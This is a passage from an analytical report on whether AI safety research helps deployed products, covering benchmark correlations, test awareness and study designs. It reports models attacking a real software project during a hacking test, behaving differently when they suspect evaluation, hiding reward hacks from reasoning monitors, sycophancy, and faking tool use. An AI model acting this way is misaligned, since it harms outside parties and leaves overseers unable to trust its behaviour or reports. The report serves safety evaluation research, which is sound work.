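4. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If a high result means danger, reverse the scale first.

The capability score of model i is:

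capability_i = Σ_j v_j B_ij

Here B_ij is the model's rescaled result on benchmark j, and v_j is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. For n models without ties, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the safety and capability rankings are the same, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues report it as a percentage.

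| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
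| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked the models' capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety, and they note that researchers have an incentive to do this when they apply for safety grants.

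The paper's standard for a high correlation is 67.5%, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. That standard, by which MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena look like ordinary capability tests, is somewhat too low because their correlations are with the capability score, which averages out the quirks of individual benchmarks. A typical benchmark therefore follows the score more closely than it follows another benchmark. The score explains about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, which implies a typical correlation of about 84% (the square root of 0.71). MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena is well below it, so users' votes seem to depend on a good deal besides capability.

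The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 30% to 80% for Chatbot Arena and about −5% to 65% for Discrim-Eval. These ranges overlap, although Ren and colleagues treat the first correlation as high and the second as low.

Some of the benchmarks don't test safety directly. GPQA, with a correlation of 77.7%, consists of graduate-level science questions. Its creators meant it for experiments on supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors. A model's score measures how much science it knows, so we shouldn't expect it to show whether the supervision works.

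The negative correlations are more worrying for users, because they suggest that some problems get worse as models become more capable. For example, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Both abilities make it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, and the training that makes models more capable tends to strengthen them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

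### A better model or a better method

Ren and colleagues don't calculate how much differential progress a particular technique brings, but a small extension of their method can. Suppose the firm that runs the airline's chatbot can rent any of five models. It asks each model questions about refunds, and the safety score is the share that the model answers without a false promise. The numbers are invented.

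| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Safety expected from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 70% | 70% |
| B | −1 | 76% | 74% |
| C | 0 | 74% | 78% |
| D | 1 | 84% | 82% |
| E | 2 | 86% | 86% |

Only B and C are out of order, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The last column comes from the straight line that best fits the results:

expected safety = 78 + 4 × capability

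The chatbot currently uses model A. The firm could switch to E, which would raise the safety score by 16 points. The line predicts exactly this gain from E's greater capability, so the switch would bring no differential safety progress.

Alternatively, the supplier could retrain A with a new method from the safety laboratory. The retrained model has a capability score of −1 and a safety score of 84%, which is 14 points higher than A's. Based on the line, greater capability accounts for 4 of those points, and the other 10 are differential safety progress.

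One objection is that travellers would be slightly better off with E. Preventing a false promise saves them the same amount whether the firm does it with a more capable model or with a safety method. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure a real safety property. They argue that this property will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on something else. That is a sensible argument about how to spend research money, but it doesn't make the property less valuable to users. It is also less persuasive for a firm that keeps a small, cheap model in use for years.

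Differential progress does affect how much credit a safety method deserves. Suppose the models that the firm can afford gain one point of capability a year. Ordinary progress then adds 4 points of safety a year, so the laboratory's 10 points are a head start of two and a half years. On a test where safety falls as capability rises, as with sycophancy, ordinary progress would never have matched a method's gain, so the method could deserve credit for much longer, unless someone else would have invented it.

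The straight line can also mislead, for much the same reason that correlations between firms' research mislead economists. Rich companies can afford both larger models and more safety training. If they pay for both, their models will be more capable and safer, and some of the effect of their safety teams' work will look like an effect of capability. The estimate of differential progress will then be too low.

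Comparing the same model with and without the method avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons, because a popular benchmark creates pressure to raise the score by any means. The type of comparison matters for the Brier score, which researchers use to measure calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The score works well for comparing methods on one model. Across different language models, however, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

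All these correlations describe chat models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating them as developers adopt new training techniques, because a technique can change how safety and capability are related. For example, if every developer used the laboratory's method on its largest models first, scores on the refund test would become more correlated with capability.

### When a model suspects a test

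A safety score is useful only if the model behaves with users roughly as it behaves in the test. OpenAI has published examples of models that wrote about hidden tests and monitors while they worked. In one, a model filling in a survey reasoned that it could lie because nobody could check its answers, but then noted that a hidden evaluation might compare them.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look more dangerous or safer than it is. If it takes its surroundings for a simulation, it may do harmful things that it would not do to real people. If it suspects that somebody is testing its alignment, it may behave unusually well.

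Finding no misbehaviour in one setting is also weak evidence about how a model will behave in another. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). In July, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. During the test, the model attacked an unrelated, real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

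Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. This rate doesn't estimate how often the deployed system would take such actions. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were also off.

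In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models on 100 hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour is. Another AI model simulated the computers and websites, so nobody could be harmed. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, which gave the model being tested a reason to look for another way in.

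| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Rarely wrote that it might be in an alignment test (2% of runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Wrote that its results were fabricated in 89% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often ran out of room to continue |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Wrote that its results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
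| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Gave up mainly because of practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% probably have different causes. GPT-5.5's written reasons for stopping were mostly practical, such as difficulty carrying out the attack, so its good score may partly reflect a lack of skill. OpenAI's later, more capable models did worse. Here a less capable model can look safer than it is, which is the reverse of the problem with MT-Bench. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring, but it may have written this because it suspected a test.

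Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 20% of the situations that could prompt it to, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2% of them. If the next version detects 99%, they will see misbehaviour in 0.2%. The new version will appear ten times safer, but it will misbehave just as often with users.

If test recognition alone explains the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, the newer model must have recognised about 99.5% of the challenges on which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That is a high rate, but it may be possible, since the challenges were all of the same kind and a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious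 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

### Replaying what really happened

Starting a test from a record of real use can make it more realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the July incident. On long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers produced such a summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. In some runs, the model continued the task and received simulated responses from the outside world. In others, the researchers instead asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

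After about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the task more often than not. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A safety test made up only of questions would have missed this. Ren and colleagues suggested a similar distinction between benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, and benchmarks of behaviour, such as MACHIAVELLI. More capable models did better on the knowledge benchmarks but worse on the behaviour ones. A company that published only its model's answers to moral questions could therefore report steady progress while the model's behaviour got worse.

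The newer models also looked much less safe in the replay than in the 100 invented challenges. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

The replay may exaggerate the danger, because the summary described an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned and prepared, and continuing somebody else's plan is different from coming up with it. Starting from a prepared attack also removed many of the practical obstacles, which may explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse here. Even so, two reasonable tests of the same model produced very different results, so a developer that publishes only one may give users the wrong impression.

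Models can also suspect that a replay is a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. All the evidence comes from hacking exercises, where a simulated network is a normal part of the task, and it may not apply to a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. A developer could test such a chatbot by replaying thousands of ordinary conversations, which would be harder to recognise as tests because they contain no invented temptations. Real conversations that tempt a model to do something seriously harmful are rarer, and most developers would not want to wait for enough of them to use in a test.

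### The Gemini training accident

Training can also make a safety measure unreliable even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any product.

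During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot.

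Google also examined a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden so that the penalty could not depend on it, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty had taught the model not to mention its hacks. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because models can also learn to hack from the ordinary rewards in training. This was a single small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

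Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in about 8% of the model's training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident.

The accident matters for deployed systems because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could raise fewer alarms after an update, and the company could easily mistake this for safer behaviour. To check, the company would have to look at what the model did. Google could do this in its training run because features of the solutions revealed the hacks. In real work, such as advising a customer, a shortcut may leave no obvious trace.

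### Whether alignment pays for itself

Some supporters of alignment research see its overlap with capability as an advantage. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay written soon after the February 2025 Paris AI summit, argues that alignment techniques often make models perform better. If so, the "alignment tax" is negative, and companies have a commercial reason to use the techniques. As evidence, the essay lists ten papers, which fall into six groups by the benefits it describes.

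| Main benefit, as the essay describes it | Papers |
|---|---|
| More accurate answers in mathematics, common sense or planning | 4 |
| Better results on several goals, including harmlessness | 2 |
| Better criticism of other models' answers | 1 |
| More factual answers based on retrieved documents | 1 |
| More precise control over a model's output | 1 |
| Less loss of ability after RLHF | 1 |

The first group is evidence of greater capability. Ren and colleagues used two mathematics benchmarks to calculate their capability score, so better results in mathematics count as a capability gain on their measure. One of the four papers describes a model that repeatedly rewrites and combines its own plans until it finds a good one. The essay calls this "aligning the inference process itself", but by that definition almost any method that produces better answers is alignment.

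The paper on RLHF supports a different conclusion from the one AE Studio wants. Its method averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which preserves more of the original abilities. This reduces the alignment tax, but the method is only useful if there is a tax to reduce. The papers on criticism and factual answers are harder to classify. Fewer false statements would help the airline's travellers, for example, but a more capable model would probably make fewer false statements too.

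AE Studio acknowledges that not every alignment technique will improve performance. It reasonably argues that safety doesn't always make a product worse, and the popularity of RLHF supports this. But the essay also says that alignment doesn't make products worse "on balance". Ten favourable examples can't establish that, because they leave out the techniques that companies tried and dropped. AE Studio does alignment research and wants the US government to fund more of it, so it has a reason to prefer the stronger claim.

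The two papers that mention harmlessness are the most relevant to transfer. One presents Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects another model's answers. According to the essay, it makes the answers more helpful, harmless and honest without any change to the original model. The other paper describes a way to train models to balance several goals, including helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and reports better results than earlier methods on all of them. Either could be an example of differential safety progress. Finding out would require measuring the same models' general capability with and without the method, as with the retrained version of model A, but the essay gives no such figures.

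## How to test for transfer

A single study probably can't test all four links of transfer, because they need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can learn why people did the research from their papers and funders, but has to look at how the product behaves to find out whether users benefited. Four study designs together cover the links.

| Design | Treatment | Comparison | Outcome | Main threat | Link tested |
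|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A model with the technique | The same model without it | Failures and false alarms on sampled real use | The replay differs from real use | Net benefit |
| Staggered introduction | Products or users that get the technique early | Those that get it later | Change in failures after each start date | Something else changes at the same time | Net benefit |
| Funding line or lottery | Applicants who narrowly win a grant | Applicants who narrowly miss one | Later uptake of their research | Too few grants | Counterfactual |
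| Matched papers | Papers with an existential-risk motive | Papers on the same topic and date with another motive | Grade of uptake | The papers differ in more than motive | Motive and uptake |

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can measure what a technique contributes by comparing two versions of the same model, one with the technique and one without. Both versions respond to the same random sample of real conversations, and graders who don't know which version wrote each answer count the failures and unnecessary refusals.

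Transfer is easiest to test for a filter or probe, because the developer can run it silently on live requests and record what it would have blocked, a practice called shadow deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of the constitutional classifiers that flagged 0.05% of production traffic in such a trial, compared with 0.38% reported for the earlier system. Most real requests are harmless, so the newer version probably raised far fewer false alarms. But the two figures come from separate studies, and the flag rate on ordinary traffic doesn't measure how many attacks a filter misses.

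A training technique is harder to remove, because the developer has to train a second version of the model without it. This is practical if the technique comes late in training and both versions can share the earlier steps. For techniques that come earlier, the developer might have to use smaller models. Two runs of the same recipe also differ a little by chance, so a small difference between single runs is weak evidence that the technique had an effect.

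OpenAI has already built most of what a replay needs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next answer. They used these answers to estimate how often three GPT-5 models would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about tools. Across the 60 estimates, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

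Replays are also hard to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as real or as tests, it labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional safety and capability tests. For ordinary conversations, this removes much of the worry that a model behaves well only because it detects a test.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. A comparison with and without a technique should be less affected by these differences, because both versions run in the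 same imperfect copy of the product and some of the error cancels out. The error would not cancel if the technique acted on a part that the copy reproduces incorrectly, such as the browser.

Replays also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 (1 − e^−3 = 0.95). One that occurs once in ten million answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Replays are therefore much better for detecting false promises about refunds than the catastrophes that motivated the research, but transfer mostly concerns the first kind of problem.

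A replay can't show that the motive mattered, because a technique gives the same result whoever paid for it. It also overstates the research's value if the developer would otherwise have used something similar. The developer can partly correct for this by replaying the conversations a third time with the next-best method, but no replay can show when that method would have become available.

### Introducing a technique at different times

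Replays leave out how people react. Attackers may rephrase a blocked request, and travellers who see fewer mistakes may stop checking the chatbot's answers. A company can include these reactions by introducing the technique to some products or users earlier than to others and comparing the results.

Suppose the chatbot firm now serves 40 airlines. It randomly chooses 20 to get the probe in March, and the other 20 get it in June. The table shows false promises per 10,000 conversations, using invented numbers.

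| Group | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from March | 21 | 8 | −13 |
| Probe from June | 20 | 15 | −5 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (8 − 21) − (15 − 20) = −8

False promises in the first group fell by 13 per 10,000 conversations, but 5 of those would probably have disappeared without the probe, perhaps because the supplier had updated its model. A firm that looked only at this group would credit the probe with all 13. The June group provides a second check, since its rate should also fall by about 8 once it gets the probe.

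The comparison group is essential because misbehaviour rates change a lot on their own. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within a single deployment was larger than the typical change from one deployment to the next. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. A before-and-after comparison of one product is therefore weak evidence unless the effect is very large.

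Drawing lots also matters because the firm would otherwise probably install the probe first at the airlines with the worst recent record. An unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one anyway, so the probe would look more effective than it is. Even with lots, the groups can affect each other. If people who trick chatbots into promising refunds move from protected airlines to unprotected ones, the June group's results get worse and the probe again looks better than it is. The firm should also avoid using airlines that already have the probe as the comparison group for later ones, because any benefit still growing at the early airlines would be subtracted from the estimate.

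User approval can't be the outcome measured, because people in OpenAI's small trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Disputed refunds would be a better measure for the airlines. As with a replay, a good result would be evidence that users benefited, whatever the researchers' motive.

### Applicants near a funding line

Grant records can help estimate what would have happened without the funding. If a fund approves every application that scores above 2.5, a project with 2.6 and one with 2.4 are probably about equally good, but only the first gets the money. We can estimate what the grants achieved by comparing the later uptake of many projects just above and just below the cutoff. This is similar to using the NIH windfalls, but it follows individual projects instead of whole fields. Choosing among similar applications by lottery would give a better estimate.

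The most usable scores come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to reduce catastrophic risks. One fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved applications whose average score was above a cutoff. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263. The managers scored carefully only near the cutoff, where this design requires precise scores.

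The line also moved, from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and later to 2.9. An application with an average of 2.3 would have succeeded in October 2022 and failed in December, so researchers could compare applications with the same score from before and after the change. They would have to allow for changes in the applicants and in AI over that time. They should also check whether unusually many averages fall just above the line, because a manager could have added a high score to get a favourite project approved.

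The LTFF has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, but it is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), almost all its applications have moved to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. Evaluators there rank projects and each funder chooses whose rankings to follow, so there is no common funding cutoff. A study would therefore be possible only if someone preserved the old scores, including those of rejected applicants. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring scale for AI risk grants, with a cutoff that is probably between 2.5 and 3.

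Other programmes are less suitable:

- **The Alignment Project.** UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 grants. Applications had to pass all five criteria, and some funders could add scores of their own, as UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains. There was therefore no single line. The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out would still make a reasonable, if small, comparison group.
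- **Open Philanthropy**, now called Coefficient Giving. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy was willing to spend substantially more than planned if the applications were good enough, so there was no fixed budget to create a line.
- **The Corrigibility Research Fund.** Its evaluator's first notes put applications into three bands, with about 75% in the lowest, according to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. Bands this wide can't identify near misses.

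MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, the first with a central review (MATS 2026). It used a score to decide who reached the third stage of selection. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains that some applicants below the cutoff got through by other routes, and only about 19% of those who passed normally advanced from the third stage. If a fellowship raised later uptake by 10 percentage points, passing the cutoff would therefore raise it by less than 2 points. Much of that effect would also come from training people rather than from the research.

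Rejected applicants may find money elsewhere, which makes grants look less useful than they are. A simple correction is:

effect of funding = difference in uptake / difference in share funded

Suppose companies take up 9% of the projects that narrowly won funding and 6% of those that narrowly lost, but 40% of the losing projects found another funder. The effect of funding is then 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 percentage points. This effect doesn't show that the result reached products sooner, because a competing team might have supplied the same technique. The study should therefore also record when companies adopted anything similar.

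Almost nobody in the field follows up rejected applicants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes that train or support people in AI safety, found none that had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Funders could start cheaply by asking applicants for permission to contact them later. They could also choose by lottery among applications that reviewers rate about equally, as some funders in other fields do. No AI safety funder appears to have published results from such a lottery.

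Most applicants to these funds are concerned about catastrophic risk, so comparing funded applicants with rejected ones tests whether the money made a difference but not whether the motive did.

### Matched papers and blind coders

Comparing papers with different motives is the only one of the four designs that tests motive directly. It adapts the matched controls of the patent studies in five steps:

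1. Choose papers that are old enough for companies to have used them.
2. Have two coders independently judge each paper's motive from its introduction, its acknowledgements and the authors' other statements. Leave out papers on which they disagree.
3. Match each paper that has an existential-risk motive with one that has a different motive. The two should have the same topic, nearly the same date and authors with the same kind of employer.
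4. Have a second team search system cards, company posts and patents for uptake, and remove names and statements of motive from what they find.
5. Have a third team, who see only the edited evidence, grade the uptake.

Matching on employer matters because a researcher at an AI company can hand a result directly to the product team. Without it, an effect of working at Anthropic could look like an effect of worrying about extinction. Blind grading matters because company statements are often vague, and a coder's opinion of existential-risk research might affect how the coder reads them. Software can't yet do the grading reliably. Septiandri and colleagues tried to identify the purpose of citations by searching for words such as "extension" and "use", but gave up when the results were poor.

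Suppose the researchers match 200 papers with an existential-risk motive to 200 others and count only uptake in testing, training or running a model. They find uptake for 24 papers in the first group (12%) and 16 in the second (8%). The standard error of the 4-point difference is:

SE = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 0.030

The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 3.0, or about −2 to 10 percentage points. The existential-risk papers might be much more useful than the others or slightly less useful, so we would learn very little from the study.

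Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, which they call 80% power. The number of papers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With 200 papers per group, the power is only about 27%, so a study of that size would usually miss a real 4-point difference. It could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, such as 17% against 8%.

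Misclassifying papers by motive increases the number needed. If 15% of the papers in each group belong in the other one, the expected difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, and the study needs about 1,800 papers per group. The formula also assumes that papers are independent. If a company hires one research team and adopts several of its methods, the papers on those methods provide less evidence than the same number from separate teams.

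There may not yet be enough papers, because most of the safety papers in Silva's collection are recent and many were not motivated by existential risk. Preprints and company reports would provide more papers.

By the same calculation, the funding-line comparison is even less feasible. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. If half of them had been just above a funding line, collecting 880 such grants at that rate would take almost eight years.

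Matching also excludes the most original papers, because a match has to be a paper on the same topic that somebody else published at about the same time. Yet the ideas in those papers are the least likely to have been adopted if their authors had not published them. The researchers should therefore report how many papers they could not match and grade those separately.

The grades of uptake don't measure benefit, so even a large, well-matched study could not show that users gained. To test for benefit, the researchers could pick some of the adopted techniques at random and ask the developers to replay conversations without them.

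### Company records and disclosure laws

The two designs that measure net benefit depend on data that companies rarely share. Strauss and colleagues list four kinds: logs of conversations with users, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used in fine-tuning, and internal test results. A study of transfer would also need the dates when a company started or stopped using each technique, the techniques it tried and dropped, and some record of where its engineers got their ideas.

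Even a company's own studies can leave out important users. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and traffic from firms that build products on OpenAI's models from their main analysis. That analysis would therefore not cover an airline's chatbot built on one of those models.

Disclosure laws help outsiders only a little. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A coder can use the published documents to grade a technique's uptake if the developer chooses to name it, but the documents contain no user conversations, and developers may remove trade secrets.

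The European Union's AI Act requires more detail about how developers train and test general-purpose models, but developers give this documentation to regulators on request, and the public gets a summary of the training data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers can use this law to study a chatbot only if the designation covers that service. None of these laws requires a company to say which papers influenced its product.

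Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) using WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with estimates from private data. The predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones 95% of the time. In a related comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations.

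These errors are large compared with the effect of many safety techniques, since even halving a failure rate changes it only by a factor of 2. Comparing results with and without a technique on the same conversations should be more accurate than estimating the rate itself. WildChat is also a poor guide to AI agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work.

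The bigger obstacle is that outsiders can't switch off a technique inside a commercial model. They can train an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, with and without the technique and replay WildChat conversations on both versions. This test would be inexpensive and useful, but it would not show the technique's effect in ChatGPT or Claude, where other safeguards may already catch the same failures.

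Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders better data through different levels of access. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. Companies would also list their model versions and how each was trained, which would be especially useful for working out when companies adopted a technique. A more modest arrangement would be enough for a replay. The developer could run it on its own computers while an outside auditor chooses the sample, hides which version wrote which answer, and publishes only the totals.

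### Results that would count against transfer

Supporters of the research could explain away almost any disappointing result by saying, for example, that companies needed more time. They should therefore agree in advance on a deadline, a way of choosing papers and the smallest effect that would matter. Williams and colleagues did something similar by publishing three hypotheses and fixing their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates of misbehavior. One hypothesis failed because, overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model.

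Very low uptake would be evidence against transfer. Suppose researchers randomly choose 300 papers from 2022 that were motivated by existential risk and find that, five years later, no company has used any of them beyond citing them. The true rate of uptake is then probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% or more, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including a paper that a company had used.

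Equal uptake among matched papers would be consistent with transfer. If companies used 8% of the papers in each group, existential-risk research would be contributing about as many techniques per paper as other research. A large enough study with this result would refute only the stronger claim that existential-risk research is unusually useful. With 880 papers per group, the 95% interval for the difference in uptake would be about −2.5 to 2.5 percentage points, which rules out a 4-point advantage. With 200 per group, the interval would be about −5 to 5 points, which includes a 4-point advantage.

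Evidence that others were about to produce the same results would be more damaging. For each adopted technique, researchers could find the earliest equivalent from a team without an existential-risk motive and measure the time between the two. If most gaps were only a few months, the research would deserve little credit, however widely companies used it. A study of projects near a funding cutoff would support the same conclusion if those that narrowly missed funding reached products as often and as early as those that narrowly won it, with estimates precise enough to rule out a useful difference.

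A replay would count against a technique if replacing it with the next-best method left failures about the same, or if its false alarms harmed users more than the technique helped them. One such result would refute the claim only for that technique. If most techniques in a random sample of those adopted failed this test, we could no longer reasonably say that existential-risk research usually improves present AI. The total benefit could still be large, because one technique with hundreds of millions of users could do more good than all the others combined.
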